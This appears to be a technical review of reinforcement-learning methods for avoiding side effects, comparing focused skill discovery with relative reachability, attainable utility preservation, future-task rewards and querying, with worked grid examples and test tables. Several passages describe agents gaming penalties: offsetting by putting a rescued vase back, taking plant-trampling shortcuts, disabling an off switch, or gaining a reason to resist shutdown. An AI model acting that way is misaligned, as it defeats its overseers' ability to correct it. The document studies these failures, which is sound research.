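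The result from the version of FourRooms with 8 skills fits this reading badly. All 8 skills targeted tools and none targeted position. Focused tool skills are supposed to bring the agent back to where it started, so an agent that begins in the top left corner should have had trouble finishing in the bottom right. Yet the focused agents performed about as well as the DUSDi agents, as in the main experiment. The paper does not explain why. Perhaps the skills behaved differently once their tool was gone, which may have been rare in training, or perhaps the agent did have single moves.

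#### Adding single moves

As in the three-by-three grid, single moves would make the shortest route available again, even if it crosses a plant.

Training in ForageWorld might not find that route. The agent would probably learn a careful solution first, because it can earn the reward with a few skills, while a solution made of single moves takes dozens of correct choices. The shortcut in the example above would then raise its return by only 4%. If the agent stopped exploring before it discovered the shortcut, the plants would survive.

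This safety is fragile because it depends on the agent not learning too well. Longer training or a better algorithm would make the shortcut easier to find and the plants less safe. Colaço Carr and colleagues don't report a test of this, but it would be easy to run one in ForageWorld by adding the four moves to the 16 skills and plotting both returns against training time.

#### Training the skills further

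Something similar would happen if the agent kept training the skills themselves on the proxy. The penalty applies only during skill discovery, so nothing would prevent a careful skill from changing to a faster route. Starting from a careful skill might even make the shortcut easier to find, because the agent can already reach the resource and needs to change its direction in only a few cells.

A common safeguard is to keep the new policy close to the old one. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes this as a way to limit the harm from a badly specified reward by constraining the agent's capabilities, and notes that developers often do it when fine-tuning language models with reinforcement learning. In ForageWorld, it might offer little protection. A policy that differs from the careful one in two cells is very close to it by most measures, but those two moves can be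 enough to kill a plant. A constraint tight enough to rule them out would also rule out many harmless improvements. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* reports a similar trade-off in its tests, where objectives based on closeness to trusted behaviour often couldn't both avoid hacking and learn the best policy.

The agent could also keep the focused penalty while it trains the skills on the task. That would probably protect the plants better, but the restraint would then come partly from a side-effect penalty during the task rather than from skill discovery alone.

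Other researchers have also kept skills fixed while the high-level policy learned the task, including Hu and colleagues and Hosseini and Soleymani Baghshah. A designer who wants the protection has to accept that the best policy may not be available, as Klissarov and colleagues described. In ForageWorld, this adds a few steps, but the agent would fail at a task that requires a movement none of the skills can produce.

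### How automatic is the restraint?

Colaço Carr and colleagues say that focused skills "automatically" avoid side effects. This is accurate in the sense that the task reward leaves out plants and the agent needs no extra penalty or human correction while it learns the task.

But by choosing which variables the skills should change, the experimenters had already told the agent which ones to preserve. No skill targets the plants in ForageWorld or the mud in MudWorld, so all 16 skills are penalized for changing them.

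They chose which variables got skills with the later tasks in mind. The agent learned separate skills for exactly the tools, resources and treasure that it would have to obtain in those tasks, and none for the variables that it was supposed to leave alone. It discovered these skills without a task reward, but the list of targets contained a strong hint about what the task would be.

Being given target variables can't explain all of the results. DUSDi had the same targets and still damaged plants, and focused skills without a side-effect penalty failed in MudWorld. But the targets make the comparison with ordinary skills less informative, because ordinary VIC, DIAYN and LSD received neither the targets nor the penalty.

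A useful test would treat all variables alike, as a designer might who doesn't know which ones matter. In ForageWorld, assigning two skills to each variable other than position would use 10 of the 16 skills and leave 6 for position. Each plant would then have two skills. To make the two skills distinguishable, the agent would learn to trample the plant with one and spare it with the other, so 3 of the 16 skills would kill plants.

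The proxy reward would not necessarily lead the trained agent to use the plant-killing skills. A skill that tramples a plant and walks home takes time and collects nothing, so a trained agent would normally avoid it unless the damage were useful, for example because a hedge blocked the way to a resource. But during learning the agent tries skills at random, and an episode of three random choices would include at least one plant-killing skill with probability 1 − (13/16)³ ≈ 46%. In a simulation, the plants are restored for the next episode, but a robot learning in a real greenhouse would destroy them early on.

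Choosing targets may still be easier than listing prohibitions. Suppose a kitchen has 200 state variables and a robot's future tasks will involve 15 of them. With focused skills, the designer names those 15 and the penalty covers the other 185, including many that nobody thought about. With an ordinary reward, the designer has to think of each thing that could go wrong. The advantage depends on somebody being able to predict roughly what the robot will need to change. If a later task, such as clearing a dead plant, involves a sixteenth variable, no skill will target it and every skill will have learned to avoid changing it. The experiments include no such task, so they show the benefit of leaving variables out of the targets without testing this drawback.

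### Larger worlds and later work

All of this evidence comes from three simulated grids in which the experimenters supplied a short list of discrete variables. Colaço Carr and colleagues plan to test larger environments and continuous sets of skills, and they are confident their approach will scale because the base methods do.

That argument covers the part of the reward that comes from the base methods, but the penalty has its own difficulties. An untouched variable in a grid has exactly the same value before and after a skill, while most measurements in a real room drift a little. Suppose there are 100 non-target variables and each ends up 5% of its range away from where it started. The penalty is then √(100 × 0.05²) × λ = 0.5λ, half the penalty for breaking a vase in an otherwise unchanged room. Breaking a vase in the drifting room would raise the penalty to about 1.12λ, an increase of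 0.62λ instead of the full λ. The designer could make the penalty ignore small changes, but would then have to decide for each variable how large a change matters.

Nobody appears to have published a replication by October 2026, and Colaço Carr and colleagues list no follow-up on their project page. The closest later work has different goals. Hosseini and Soleymani Baghshah tested SUSD, which does not penalize changes to other variables, in larger, continuous worlds. In one test, ten simulated agents ran randomly chosen skills for 20,000 steps, and the researchers counted the different positions each agent visited. SUSD covered substantially more positions than DUSDi, both on average and for the agent that explored least. DUSDi's good coverage in FourRooms may therefore not carry over to larger worlds, and nobody has tested whether the coverage of focused skills would.

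*Going Beyond State-Reaching* (2026) criticizes most skills for aiming at a complete state, a criticism that also applies to VIC. A robot that learns to grab a cup this way ties the skill to the position of every other object on the table. When something novel happens during exploration, the proposed algorithm identifies the few state features responsible and trains a skill to reproduce only those. In tests that included the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, this did better than learning without skills and better than using skills that target complete states. It could also reduce the need to choose targets by hand. But a goal that depends on only a few features is like a focused skill with λ = 0, because whether the agent breaks the other objects on the table doesn't affect its reward.

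*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) describes a test much closer to ForageWorld. It also uses a small world with a deliberate gap between the proxy and the true reward, so that experimenters can measure exactly how a remedy affects the gap. Its remedy is constrained reinforcement learning, which limits the agent's behaviour in addition to rewarding it. In both studies, the experimenters knew in advance what the proxy left out. In a harder test, one group would choose the variables and skill targets, and a second group would independently decide which changes count as damage.

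## Comparison with side-effect penalties applied during the task

Most research on side effects leaves the agent's skills alone and changes the task reward instead. At each step, the agent receives

task reward − β × d(current state; baseline state)

The deviation measure d is how far the current state is from a baseline, such as the agent's starting state, and β is the weight of the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues separated the choice of baseline from the choice of deviation measure in 2018 because each causes its own problems. They prefer a penalty to a strict ban on irreversible actions because some tasks require such actions. For example, making an omelette requires breaking eggs.

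### Counting the states that remain reachable

Relative reachability measures how many states the agent can no longer get to:

d = (1 / number of states) × Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

The sum runs over all states s. R(x; s) is γᴺ, where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to s. In the undiscounted version, R is 1 if the agent can reach s from x and 0 otherwise.

In the three-by-three grid, the agent can reach all 32 possible states from its starting cell. Stepping on the plant puts the 15 states with a living plant out of reach, for a penalty of 15/32 ≈ 0.47. Taking the resource incurs the same penalty, because it puts the 15 states with the resource still in place out of reach. Seven states belong to both groups, so the straight route loses 23 states in total and the detour loses 15. If the agent is penalized once for each loss, when it happens, the returns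 are as follows.

| β | Straight over the plant | Around the plant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| 0.3 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| 3 | −1.18 | −0.30 |

The detour is the best choice when β is between 0.49 and 2.13. Above 2.13, the agent does better by staying at home. The designer didn't have to specify the plant, but the measure treats the plant and the resource alike, and only the task reward makes the resource worth taking.

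The penalty grows with the amount of damage but levels off quickly. In a room with ten vases, breaking the first makes half of all states unreachable, the second another quarter, and the tenth only a thousandth. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting some states more than others, perhaps by learning the weights from human feedback. They acknowledge that the exact measure is impractical beyond small grids, because it requires computing the reachability of every state from every other.

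### Preserving the ability to earn other rewards

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with a set of auxiliary rewards that the agent never has to collect. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), penalises an action for changing how much of each auxiliary reward the agent could earn:

penalty = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|

AUP reward = task reward − λ × penalty / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, do nothing)

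Qᵢ(s, a) is the return the agent could get from auxiliary reward i by taking action a now and pursuing only that reward afterwards. The auxiliary rewards can be random numbers. An action that ruins one goal tends to ruin many others, so an agent that preserves its ability to pursue random goals will often preserve its ability to pursue the right one.

If each of the grid's 32 states gets a random auxiliary reward between 0 and 1, collected for every step the agent spends there, a patient agent would go to the best state it can reach and stay. The highest of n random rewards averages n/(n + 1), so trampling the plant lowers the average attainable reward from 32/33 ≈ 0.970 to 17/18 ≈ 0.944, a loss of 2.6%. A given set of rewards shows a loss only if the best state is among the 15 that became unreachable, which happens 47% of the time. With five sets, the probability that at least one shows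 a loss is 96%. Turner and colleagues likewise found that five random auxiliary rewards were enough to keep an agent from pushing a crate into a corner.

With many auxiliary rewards, the detour becomes the better route in this example once λ exceeds about 3.5. But if collecting the resource ends the episode, the agent can't earn auxiliary reward afterwards, and the scaled penalty for collecting it is 1. The detour is then the best choice only for λ between 0.87 and 1. In the tests by Turner and colleagues, reaching the goal ended the episode, and no agent with λ above 1 reached it.

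### Rewarding possible future tasks

In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues derived a similar measure from a reason for caring about side effects, which is that somebody may want the agent to do something else in the same place later. The agent receives an extra reward for the tasks it could still complete:

extra reward = β × D × Σᵢ F(i) × γ^Nᵢ

Future task i is to reach one particular state. F(i) is the probability of that task, Nᵢ is the number of steps it would take, and D is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before then. In the grid, if all 32 states are equally likely future goals, an agent that takes the detour can still complete 17 of the 32 tasks when it finishes, while one that takes the straight route can complete nine. If distances are ignored, the extra reward favours the detour for the same values of β as relative reachability does, from 0.49 to 2.13.

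This reward also gives the agent a reason to stop other people from using things up. Krakovna and colleagues therefore added a reference agent that follows a default policy, such as doing nothing. A future task counts only once both agents could have completed it, so the agent gains nothing by saving a dish that somebody would otherwise have eaten. They show that in deterministic worlds this version gives the same incentives as relative reachability and never rewards interference.

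The tests used small grids. Sushi is the conveyor-belt restaurant, where taking the dish counts as interference. In Vase, a vase stands on the shortest path, and in Box, taking the quickest route means pushing a box into a corner. In the two Soko-coin worlds, the agent collects two or three coins and can push the same number of boxes into places from which it can't retrieve them. The table gives the average number of interferences or side effects per episode.

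| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no default policy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks with default policy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| The same, with a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

A reward for being able to return to the start stops discouraging side effects once the agent takes an irreversible step that the task requires, because the agent can then no longer return, whatever else it does. The exact method ran out of memory with three coins. The neural network could handle three coins, but the agent still misplaced about a third of the boxes.

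### What to compare the current state with

The starting state is the simplest baseline, but as in the sushi restaurant, it gives the agent a reason to prevent changes people make, such as a gardener digging up the plant.

An inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The gardener's work appears in both the baseline and the actual state, so it adds no penalty. However, the agent can lower its penalty by undoing its own task, which is called offsetting. In one test, a vase on a conveyor belt will fall off and break unless the agent removes it. Since the vase breaks in the baseline, an intact vase counts as a deviation. The agent therefore takes the vase off the belt, collects its reward and puts the vase back.

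Turner and colleagues therefore used stepwise inaction, which compares each action with doing nothing for that one step. The agent is penalized for an action once and can't cancel the penalty later. But if it drops a vase from a tall building, the vase will break whatever the agent does next, so the breakage brings no penalty. To account for delayed effects, the agent has to simulate what would happen with and without its action.

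Even this can fail, as an example from Krakovna and colleagues shows. An agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. With the simulation, the agent receives the penalty for the vase when it opens the door. After that, a broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent has no reason to close the door. They recommend going back to the inaction baseline and using a task reward that continues for as long as the task remains done. The continuing reward would stop the agent from putting the rescued vase back on the belt.

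Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object that such a reward may be large enough to make the agent ignore other damage, and that it gives the agent a reason to resist being switched off. They would rather have the agent work out which changes are consequences of the goal, such as the vase being intact, and which were only steps towards it, such as the open door, and be free to undo only the steps. They also point out that doing nothing is not always safe. A car that stops steering on a motorway will crash, and almost anything else the car does looks harmless compared with that.

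Turner and colleagues changed one part of AUP at a time and tested each version on five small grids. The agent passed if it avoided pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off switch, putting a vase back on the belt after rescuing it, and blocking a pallet on its way to someone.

| Method | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
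| Starting-state baseline | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ |
| Inaction baseline | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ |
| Penalises only decreases | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| No simulation of later effects | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Relative reachability | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ |
| No penalty | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |

AUP penalises gains as well as losses because an agent that is about to be shut down can earn more of every auxiliary reward by disabling the off switch, and a penalty on decreases alone permits that. Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising gains also discourages useful improvements. Relative reachability failed two of the five tests, but it used an inaction baseline and penalised only decreases. Turner and colleagues expect it would pass all five with their design choices.

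### A larger test in SafeLife

These grids have at most a few dozen states. Turner and colleagues later tested AUP in SafeLife, a game with billions of states. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earns a reward for creating grey cells in marked areas or for removing red ones. The reward does not depend on the green cells, which the agent can destroy or disturb just by walking past. The side-effect score measures how much the final arrangement of green cells differs from the one there would have been without the agent.

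The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what it saw into a single number. That number served as the only auxiliary reward, because random rewards for individual states would be far too hard to learn here. The agent spent a million steps learning to maximise that reward, then 3.9 million steps learning the task with the penalty. The table compares AUP with the same learning algorithm without a penalty. The last column describes a simpler method, which penalises every cell that differs from its initial value.

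| Task | Side effects with AUP | Reward with AUP | Penalty for every changed cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create cells, easy | 28% | Higher | Few side effects, less reward than AUP |
| Create cells, more green cells | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects than AUP, less reward |
| Remove cells | About 75% | Equal | Far fewer side effects than AUP, less reward |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 39% | 111% | Usually no reward at all |

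Like the penalty for focused skills, the simpler method adds up the variables that differ from a starting point. It protected the green cells well in the three static tasks. In the fourth, where cells changed on their own, the agent wandered without doing its task. Focused skills could have the same problem in an environment that changes on its own, though only for the length of one skill at a time.

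AUP's results also vary with the levels. In a separate set of runs on the easy task, the same settings left just over half of the side effects instead of 28%. Four or eight auxiliary rewards did worse than one, the opposite of the result in the small grids. Turner and colleagues could not explain why. Raising λ far enough made the agent stop moving. The main comparison tested agents on the levels they had trained on, and nothing prevented them from destroying green cells during training.

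### Asking which variables may change

An agent can also ask a person which variables it may change. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) starts from a list of state variables, as focused skill discovery does. The agent knows that it may change some of them and must not change others. It treats the rest, which it is unsure about, as forbidden until a person says otherwise. It then computes the best policy that never enters a state in which a forbidden variable differs from its initial value. This is stricter than the focused penalty, since the agent may not even open a door and close it again.

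Asking about every unknown variable would burden the user, so the agent first discards those that no good plan would change. In the paper's example, a robot must switch something off in another room. The quickest route dirties a carpet, and slower ones involve moving a box or opening a door. Another box and another door are out of the way, so the robot would leave them alone whatever the user allowed, and it never asks about them.

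If the agent may ask only once, about at most k variables, it chooses the question with the smallest maximum regret:

regret(q) = max [u(q′, c) − u(q, c)], over all other questions q′ and all sets c of variables the user would allow

Here u(q, c) is the return of the best permitted policy after the user answers question q. In the three-by-three grid, the plant is the only variable worth asking about. Without an answer, the agent takes the detour and gets a return of 0.729. If the user doesn't mind losing the plant, asking raises the return to 0.9, so the maximum regret of not asking is 0.171.

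If walls close off the top and bottom rows, no permitted route exists, and the agent cannot act until it learns whether a side effect is allowed. Zhang, Durfee and Singh's *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* gives an algorithm for this case that finds a safe policy, or proves that none exists, by asking about as few side effects as possible.

### Harmless changes and the weight of the penalty

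The automatic penalties measure the size of a change, which can differ greatly from the harm it does. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for each kilogram of waste. The controller may choose a reaction that releases a little poison over one that releases a lot of oxygen. No value of λ fixes this, because a high one shuts the plant down and a low one still favours the poison. The penalty would also discourage the controller from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if it could do so for free. Auxiliary rewards could reflect which changes people mind, but someone would have to write them and could get them wrong, as with any other reward.

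Chaotic environments cause a different problem. If every movement eventually changes the weather, any action leads to a very different world from doing nothing. A strong penalty then stops the agent from acting, while a weak one no longer distinguishes a slightly different breeze from a hurricane. The problem would be worse for an agent that predicts more accurately, because it can foresee more of these differences.

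Designers usually start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does its task. Lindner and colleagues warn that the useful range can be so narrow that a designer misses it, and the agent goes straight from doing nothing to causing damage. In the grid example where collecting the resource ends the episode, the useful range is 0.87 to 1, so lowering λ from 1.05 in steps of 0.2 would miss it.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) addresses this by adjusting λ while the agent is in use. It extends AUP from auxiliary returns to arbitrary scores and sets λ with conformal methods, which are statistical techniques that control how often errors occur. This gives a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, but the guarantee depends on judging correctly which outcomes are undesirable. It also permits occasional failures, which may be acceptable if the agent tramples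 plants but not if it injures people.

### Penalties and focused skills on the same problem

| Method | What it has to know | Changes the agent can undo | For a new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focused skills | State variables and targets | Free if undone before the skill ends | Keeps the skills, learns which to choose |
| Relative reachability | A baseline and which states lead to which | Free or cheap | Keeps the reachability estimates, learns a new policy |
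| AUP | A default action and auxiliary rewards | Cheap | Keeps the auxiliary values, learns a new policy |
| Future tasks | A default policy and likely future tasks | Cheap | Keeps the future-task values, learns a new policy |
| Querying | State variables, a full model and a person to ask | Forbidden without permission | Plans again and may ask again |

For AUP, the number of steps needed to make and undo a change limits how much that change can affect attainable return. Turner and colleagues prove that if the agent can get from one state to another and back in at most k steps each way, the attainable return from any auxiliary reward between 0 and 1 differs between the two states by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.996 and k = 5, that is about 5 out of a possible 250.

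Relative reachability, AUP and the future-tasks reward need no list of variables, which is a considerable advantage outside toy worlds. However, the agent has to learn each new task with the penalty in place, and while it is still learning, it may cause the damage it will later avoid. Focused skills shift most of this burden to the discovery phase, so an agent that explores a new task with these skills does less harm from the start.

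At β = 1, an agent with a relative reachability penalty takes the detour when there is one. In the walled-off grid, where there isn't, it tramples the plant because the resource is worth more than the loss. An agent trained with focused skills at λ = 4 would never have learned to fetch the resource in that grid, because the penalty for trampling the plant is larger than anything the skill could earn. The best behaviour depends on how much the plant matters, and only a querying agent would ask about that.

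Colaço Carr and colleagues did not compare focused skills with these penalties. The published results can't be compared directly either, because the worlds and the measures of damage differ. ForageWorld would suit a direct comparison, since AUP works in grids of that kind, but the AUP agent should get as many extra training steps as the other agent uses for skill discovery. Combining the two methods would also be worth trying. If an agent had focused skills as well as single moves, a penalty during the task could remove the incentive to take the shortcut that single moves allow.

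### Should an agent seek control or avoid it?

Skill discovery trains agents to gain control over their environment, whereas Amodei and colleagues discuss penalising empowerment so that an agent stays out of positions from which it could easily do harm. For example, they would prefer a cleaning robot not to bring a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics, even if it doesn't plan to use the water there.

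Empowerment is a poor measure of side effects because it captures how precisely an agent controls its environment rather than how much it affects. A button that cuts the power to a million houses adds at most one bit, the same as the ability to trample the plant in the grid. A bystander who writes down which of eight signals a robot gives adds three bits, although this changes almost nothing. Penalizing empowerment can even cause damage, because an agent could lower its empowerment by breaking a vase or killing the plant, which removes the option of doing so later.

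Turner and colleagues add that empowerment depends too much on how the designer encodes the actions. If one action moves a robot two cells instead of one, its empowerment over five actions rises, even though it can eventually reach the same places. *AI Safety Gridworlds* mentions a narrower target, the irreversible or "destructive" part of empowerment.

Maximising empowerment instead would discourage irreversible damage, as Krakovna and colleagues note, but it would also reward the agent for interfering with other people. Penalising only a loss of empowerment doesn't work well either. If an agent destroyed a vase and put a plate of sushi in its place, it might have as many options as before and so receive no penalty.

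The two approaches disagree less than it seems, because they apply at different stages. Amodei and colleagues are concerned with the situations an agent gets into during a task, while skill discovery uses a measure of control to decide what the agent should practise beforehand. But practice affects what happens later, and each side has a reasonable case.

One argument for learning control is that careful behaviour often takes more skill than careless behaviour. Cathomen and colleagues trained a walking robot that rammed a box because it had never learned a gentler way to move one. Penalties also depend on knowing what the agent could do. AUP has to learn how to pursue its auxiliary rewards before it can protect them. Krakovna and colleagues suggest approximating relative reachability with a set of learned policies for reaching distinct states, much as Gregor and colleagues approximate empowerment.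 Skill discovery could provide those policies.

The argument against skills is that they make harmful outcomes easier to find. An agent that picks among four moves at random produces a particular eight-move sequence once in 65,536 attempts on average. If that sequence is one of 16 skills and the agent picks among them at random, it produces the sequence once in 16 attempts. If the sequence breaks a vase and the task reward ignores vases, an agent with skills will break many more vases while it learns, and it is more likely to discover any advantage in breaking them.

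None of the focused skills should end with a broken vase, because the vase is not a target variable. This reasoning works well for things the agent never needs to change, but it is weaker for targets that can have large effects on other things. If a robot has to operate a button that cuts power to houses, the button must be a target variable. Unless the state also includes the houses, a skill that leaves them all without power counts as having no side effects.

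## Where the state variables come from

The houses are one example of a general problem. When a focused skill changes something outside the list of state variables, the change adds nothing to the skill's side-effect count or its penalty. Such gaps are common because an agent's state often includes only the features that matter for its assigned task, as Saisubramanian and colleagues point out. They add that attainable utility and relative reachability also assume that the state is sufficient. If the state is the same whether a vase is whole or broken, neither method can penalise breaking it.

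A designer could try to list nearly everything. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of ways to build agents that change little, describes a "twenty-billion question" measure with features such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange. The features should be detailed but coarse enough to leave out the positions of atoms, and someone still has to decide how coarse. Drift would also dominate the focused penalty on such a list. If each variable drifted by 5% of its range, the penalty would be about 7,000λ, and breaking a vase would add less than a ten-thousandth of λ.

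### The same push in different coordinates

The form of the list matters as well as its length. Suppose a robot pushes a vase one metre across a four-by-four-metre room. The table gives the number of changed variables and the focused penalty, which divides each change by the largest possible change in that variable.

| How the list records the vase's position | Push to the east | Push to the north-east |
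|---|---|---|
| Two variables: east and north | 1 changed, 0.25λ | 2 changed, 0.25λ |
| Two variables: north-east and north-west | 2 changed, 0.18λ | 1 changed, 0.18λ |
| One variable holding both coordinates | 1 changed, 0.18λ | 1 changed, 0.18λ |

These differences are small, but other coordinates can hide a side effect completely. If the list gives the vase's position relative to the robot, as a robot's camera might, this variable changes when the robot walks away from a stationary vase but stays the same when the robot pushes the vase along in front of it. A skill that targets the robot's own position is then penalised less for pushing the vase along than for leaving it in place.

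All these lists contain the same information, since anyone who knows the robot's position can convert one into another. Mutual information with the whole state is therefore the same for all of them, so ordinary VIC's objective doesn't depend on which list is used. The choice of list matters for focused skills because they divide the state into parts.

The lists of variables in published experiments reflect similar choices. The household environment of Hu and colleagues groups 42 numbers into four variables: the robot's location, the state of the electric appliances, the objects in view, and the robot's joints. Because all the appliances share one variable, switching off a lamp and switching off everything would each count as one change. The objects in view can change when the robot just turns its head. This grouping did no harm in an experiment about control, but it would be a poor basis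 for counting side effects.

Colaço Carr and colleagues used a single count of muddy cells in MudWorld to keep the state simple, which makes the penalty much smaller than it would be with one variable per cell. In the earlier example, the trip to the puddle dirties three cells and brings a penalty of 0.1λ. With one variable per cell, the penalty would be √3 × λ ≈ 1.73λ. At λ = 4 that is 6.9, more than the skill could earn, so the agent would do better to leave the treasure alone.

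### Learning variables by acting

A robot with a camera receives pixels, not a list of state variables. Pixels make bad state variables because a passing cloud changes thousands of them, while a crack in a vase changes only a few. Hosseini and Soleymani Baghshah note that an encoder, a neural network that turns an image into a short list of numbers, could supply the variables, but in their experiments they assume direct access to the state. Cathomen and colleagues leave it to the user to divide the state into variables.

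The usual way to train an encoder is to require that a second network can reconstruct the image from its numbers. This doesn't determine which numbers the encoder learns. If x and y are enough to redraw a square on a grid, then x + y and x − y are too. *Independently Controllable Factors* (2017) proposed using the agent's own actions to choose between them. The agent learns a set of features and, for each feature, a policy that should change that feature and no other. The selectivity of feature k measures how well this works:

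selectivity = E[ |change in feature k| / Σⱼ |change in feature j| ]

Suppose the square moves one cell to the right. With the features x and y, only x changes, and its selectivity is 1. With x + y and x − y, both features change by 1, and each has a selectivity of 1/2. Training minimises the reconstruction error minus a multiple of the selectivities, so it favours x and y. This result depends on the agent's controls, and if the four actions moved the square diagonally, the same objective would favour x + y and x − y.

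The experiments were small. On a 12-by-12-pixel grid with a movable square, two of four features recovered the square's horizontal position and the other two its vertical position. This still worked when up to half of the moves failed or went in a random direction. With two handwritten digits that the agent could move separately, selectivity alone recovered all four coordinates almost exactly, though training was slower without the reconstruction error.

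These policies look like focused skills, but their features can adapt to the behaviour. In focused skill discovery the list of state variables is fixed, so the agent can raise its reward only by behaving differently. With learned features, if a robot breaks a vase every time it practises going east, the encoder can merge "further east" and "vase broken" into one feature, and the policy that breaks the vase then has a perfect selectivity of 1.

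### Action-Controllable Factorization

*From Pixels to Factors* (Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris, 2025) separates the two problems. Its method, Action-Controllable Factorization (ACF), learns only the variables, from recorded transitions. The paper's example is a desk lamp with two switches, one for power and one that changes the light between warm and cold. The lamp may occasionally flicker or change colour even if nobody touches the switches. Comparing what happens after pressing the power switch with what happens after doing nothing isolates the on/off variable, and the same comparison for the other switch isolates the colour.

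The agent therefore needs a do-nothing action. ACF assumes that each variable an action doesn't affect behaves just as it would if the agent had done nothing:

P(next s | s, a) = ∏ P(next sᵢ | s, a) × ∏ P(next sⱼ | s, nothing)

The first product covers the variables that action a affects, and the second covers the rest. Dividing their product by the probability of the same next state after doing nothing cancels the factors for the unaffected variables. For example, suppose the lamp is off and its light is set to warm. The lamp turns on with probability 0.02 if left alone and 0.98 if the power switch is pressed. In both cases, the light turns cold with probability 0.03.

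| Next state | After pressing the power switch | After doing nothing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| On, warm | 0.9506 | 0.0194 | 49 |
| On, cold | 0.0294 | 0.0006 | 49 |
| Off, warm | 0.0194 | 0.9506 | 0.02 |
| Off, cold | 0.0006 | 0.0294 | 0.02 |

The ratio depends on the power, not the colour. The agent gets the same ratio from images as from the true states, because the factor that converts between state and image probabilities also cancels. The agent can therefore learn about the hidden variables from pixels.

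An encoder turns each image into a list of components z. For each component, a network then gives a score E(next zᵢ, a, z), which should be high when that next value is likely. The scores add up to the logarithm of the transition probability, apart from a constant, so the logarithm of the ratio is

Σᵢ [ E(next zᵢ, a, z) − E(next zᵢ, nothing, z) ]

Training minimises a weighted sum of four losses:

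- The forward loss is low when the scores pick out the true next state from among states taken from other transitions.
- The inverse loss is low when the scores reveal which action led from one state to the next.
- The ratio loss trains one classifier per action to distinguish that action's transitions from those of other actions, using the ratio above.
- The policy loss trains an estimate of how often the agent chose each action, so that common actions don't distort the classifiers.

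The forward and inverse losses make the encoder keep the information needed to predict the effects of actions. They don't separate the variables, because rotated components, such as the vase's north-east and north-west coordinates, can fit the data equally well. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues conjecture that the ratio loss separates them, since the classifiers compete to capture what is distinctive about each action.

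### When the variables are guaranteed

Their identifiability theorem gives conditions under which each learned component matches exactly one true variable:

- Images and states correspond one to one and smoothly, the encoder preserves this, and the possible states form a single connected region.
- For every variable, some action changes it in a way that differs enough from its natural behaviour.
- The scores match the true log-probabilities.
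- For every action, the difference in scores between acting and doing nothing depends on at most one component.

The proof uses how the log ratio changes when the next state changes slightly. For a given action, the ratio changes with only one true variable and, by the last condition, with only one learned component. The chain rule relates these two rates of change through the matrix of derivatives of the components with respect to the variables. This is only possible if each row of the matrix has a single non-zero entry, so each component depends on a single variable. Because the states form a connected region, that variable is the same throughout the region.

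The components may come out in any order, and each may be a stretched or reversed version of its variable. The definition of side effects still works well, because a value that hasn't changed still looks unchanged after stretching, but the size of the penalty can change. For example, if a component is the cube of a position that runs from 0 to 1, moving from 0 to 0.5 counts as 0.125 of the range instead of 0.5.

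The theorem offers limited reassurance, because its last condition concerns the solution that training finds, and only the conjecture about the ratio loss suggests that training will find one that meets it. The theorem also requires a connected region, which rules out variables with two separate values, such as whether a plant is alive or dead. It therefore doesn't strictly cover most grid worlds, including those used to test the method.

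### Tests from pixels

Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues used 32-by-32-pixel images and 150,000 transitions per world. In Taxi, a taxi carries a passenger around a five-by-five grid. In their version of FourRooms, the agent can turn, and the direction it faces determines which coordinate changes when it moves forward. DoorKey adds a key and a door that the agent can open.

To score a method, they trained small networks to predict each true variable from each learned component and measured the predictions by R², where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. They matched components to variables in the best possible way and averaged R² over the matched pairs, which should ideally give 1. They also averaged the strongest link between each variable and a component that should be unrelated to it. This score should ideally be 0, but it can't reach 0 when the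 variables themselves are related.

The comparison included a general contrastive method (GCL), a method based on sparse effects (DMS), and Markov State Abstractions (MSA), which uses forward and inverse predictions without trying to separate variables. ACF did best overall in all three worlds. DMS assumes one fixed pattern of effects and had difficulty converging in FourRooms, where the pattern depends on the agent's direction. In Taxi, ACF still outperformed the other methods even though the passenger can move only together with the taxi.

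Exact scores are available for DoorKey, the hardest of the three, where the researchers also tested the method with parts removed. Each row gives the average over five training runs ± the standard deviation.

| Version | Matched pairs (ideal 1) | Strongest wrong link (ideal 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Full ACF | 0.565 ± 0.042 | 0.250 ± 0.021 |
| Without the forward loss | 0.199 ± 0.059 | 0.103 ± 0.034 |
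| Without the inverse loss | 0.529 ± 0.027 | 0.192 ± 0.028 |
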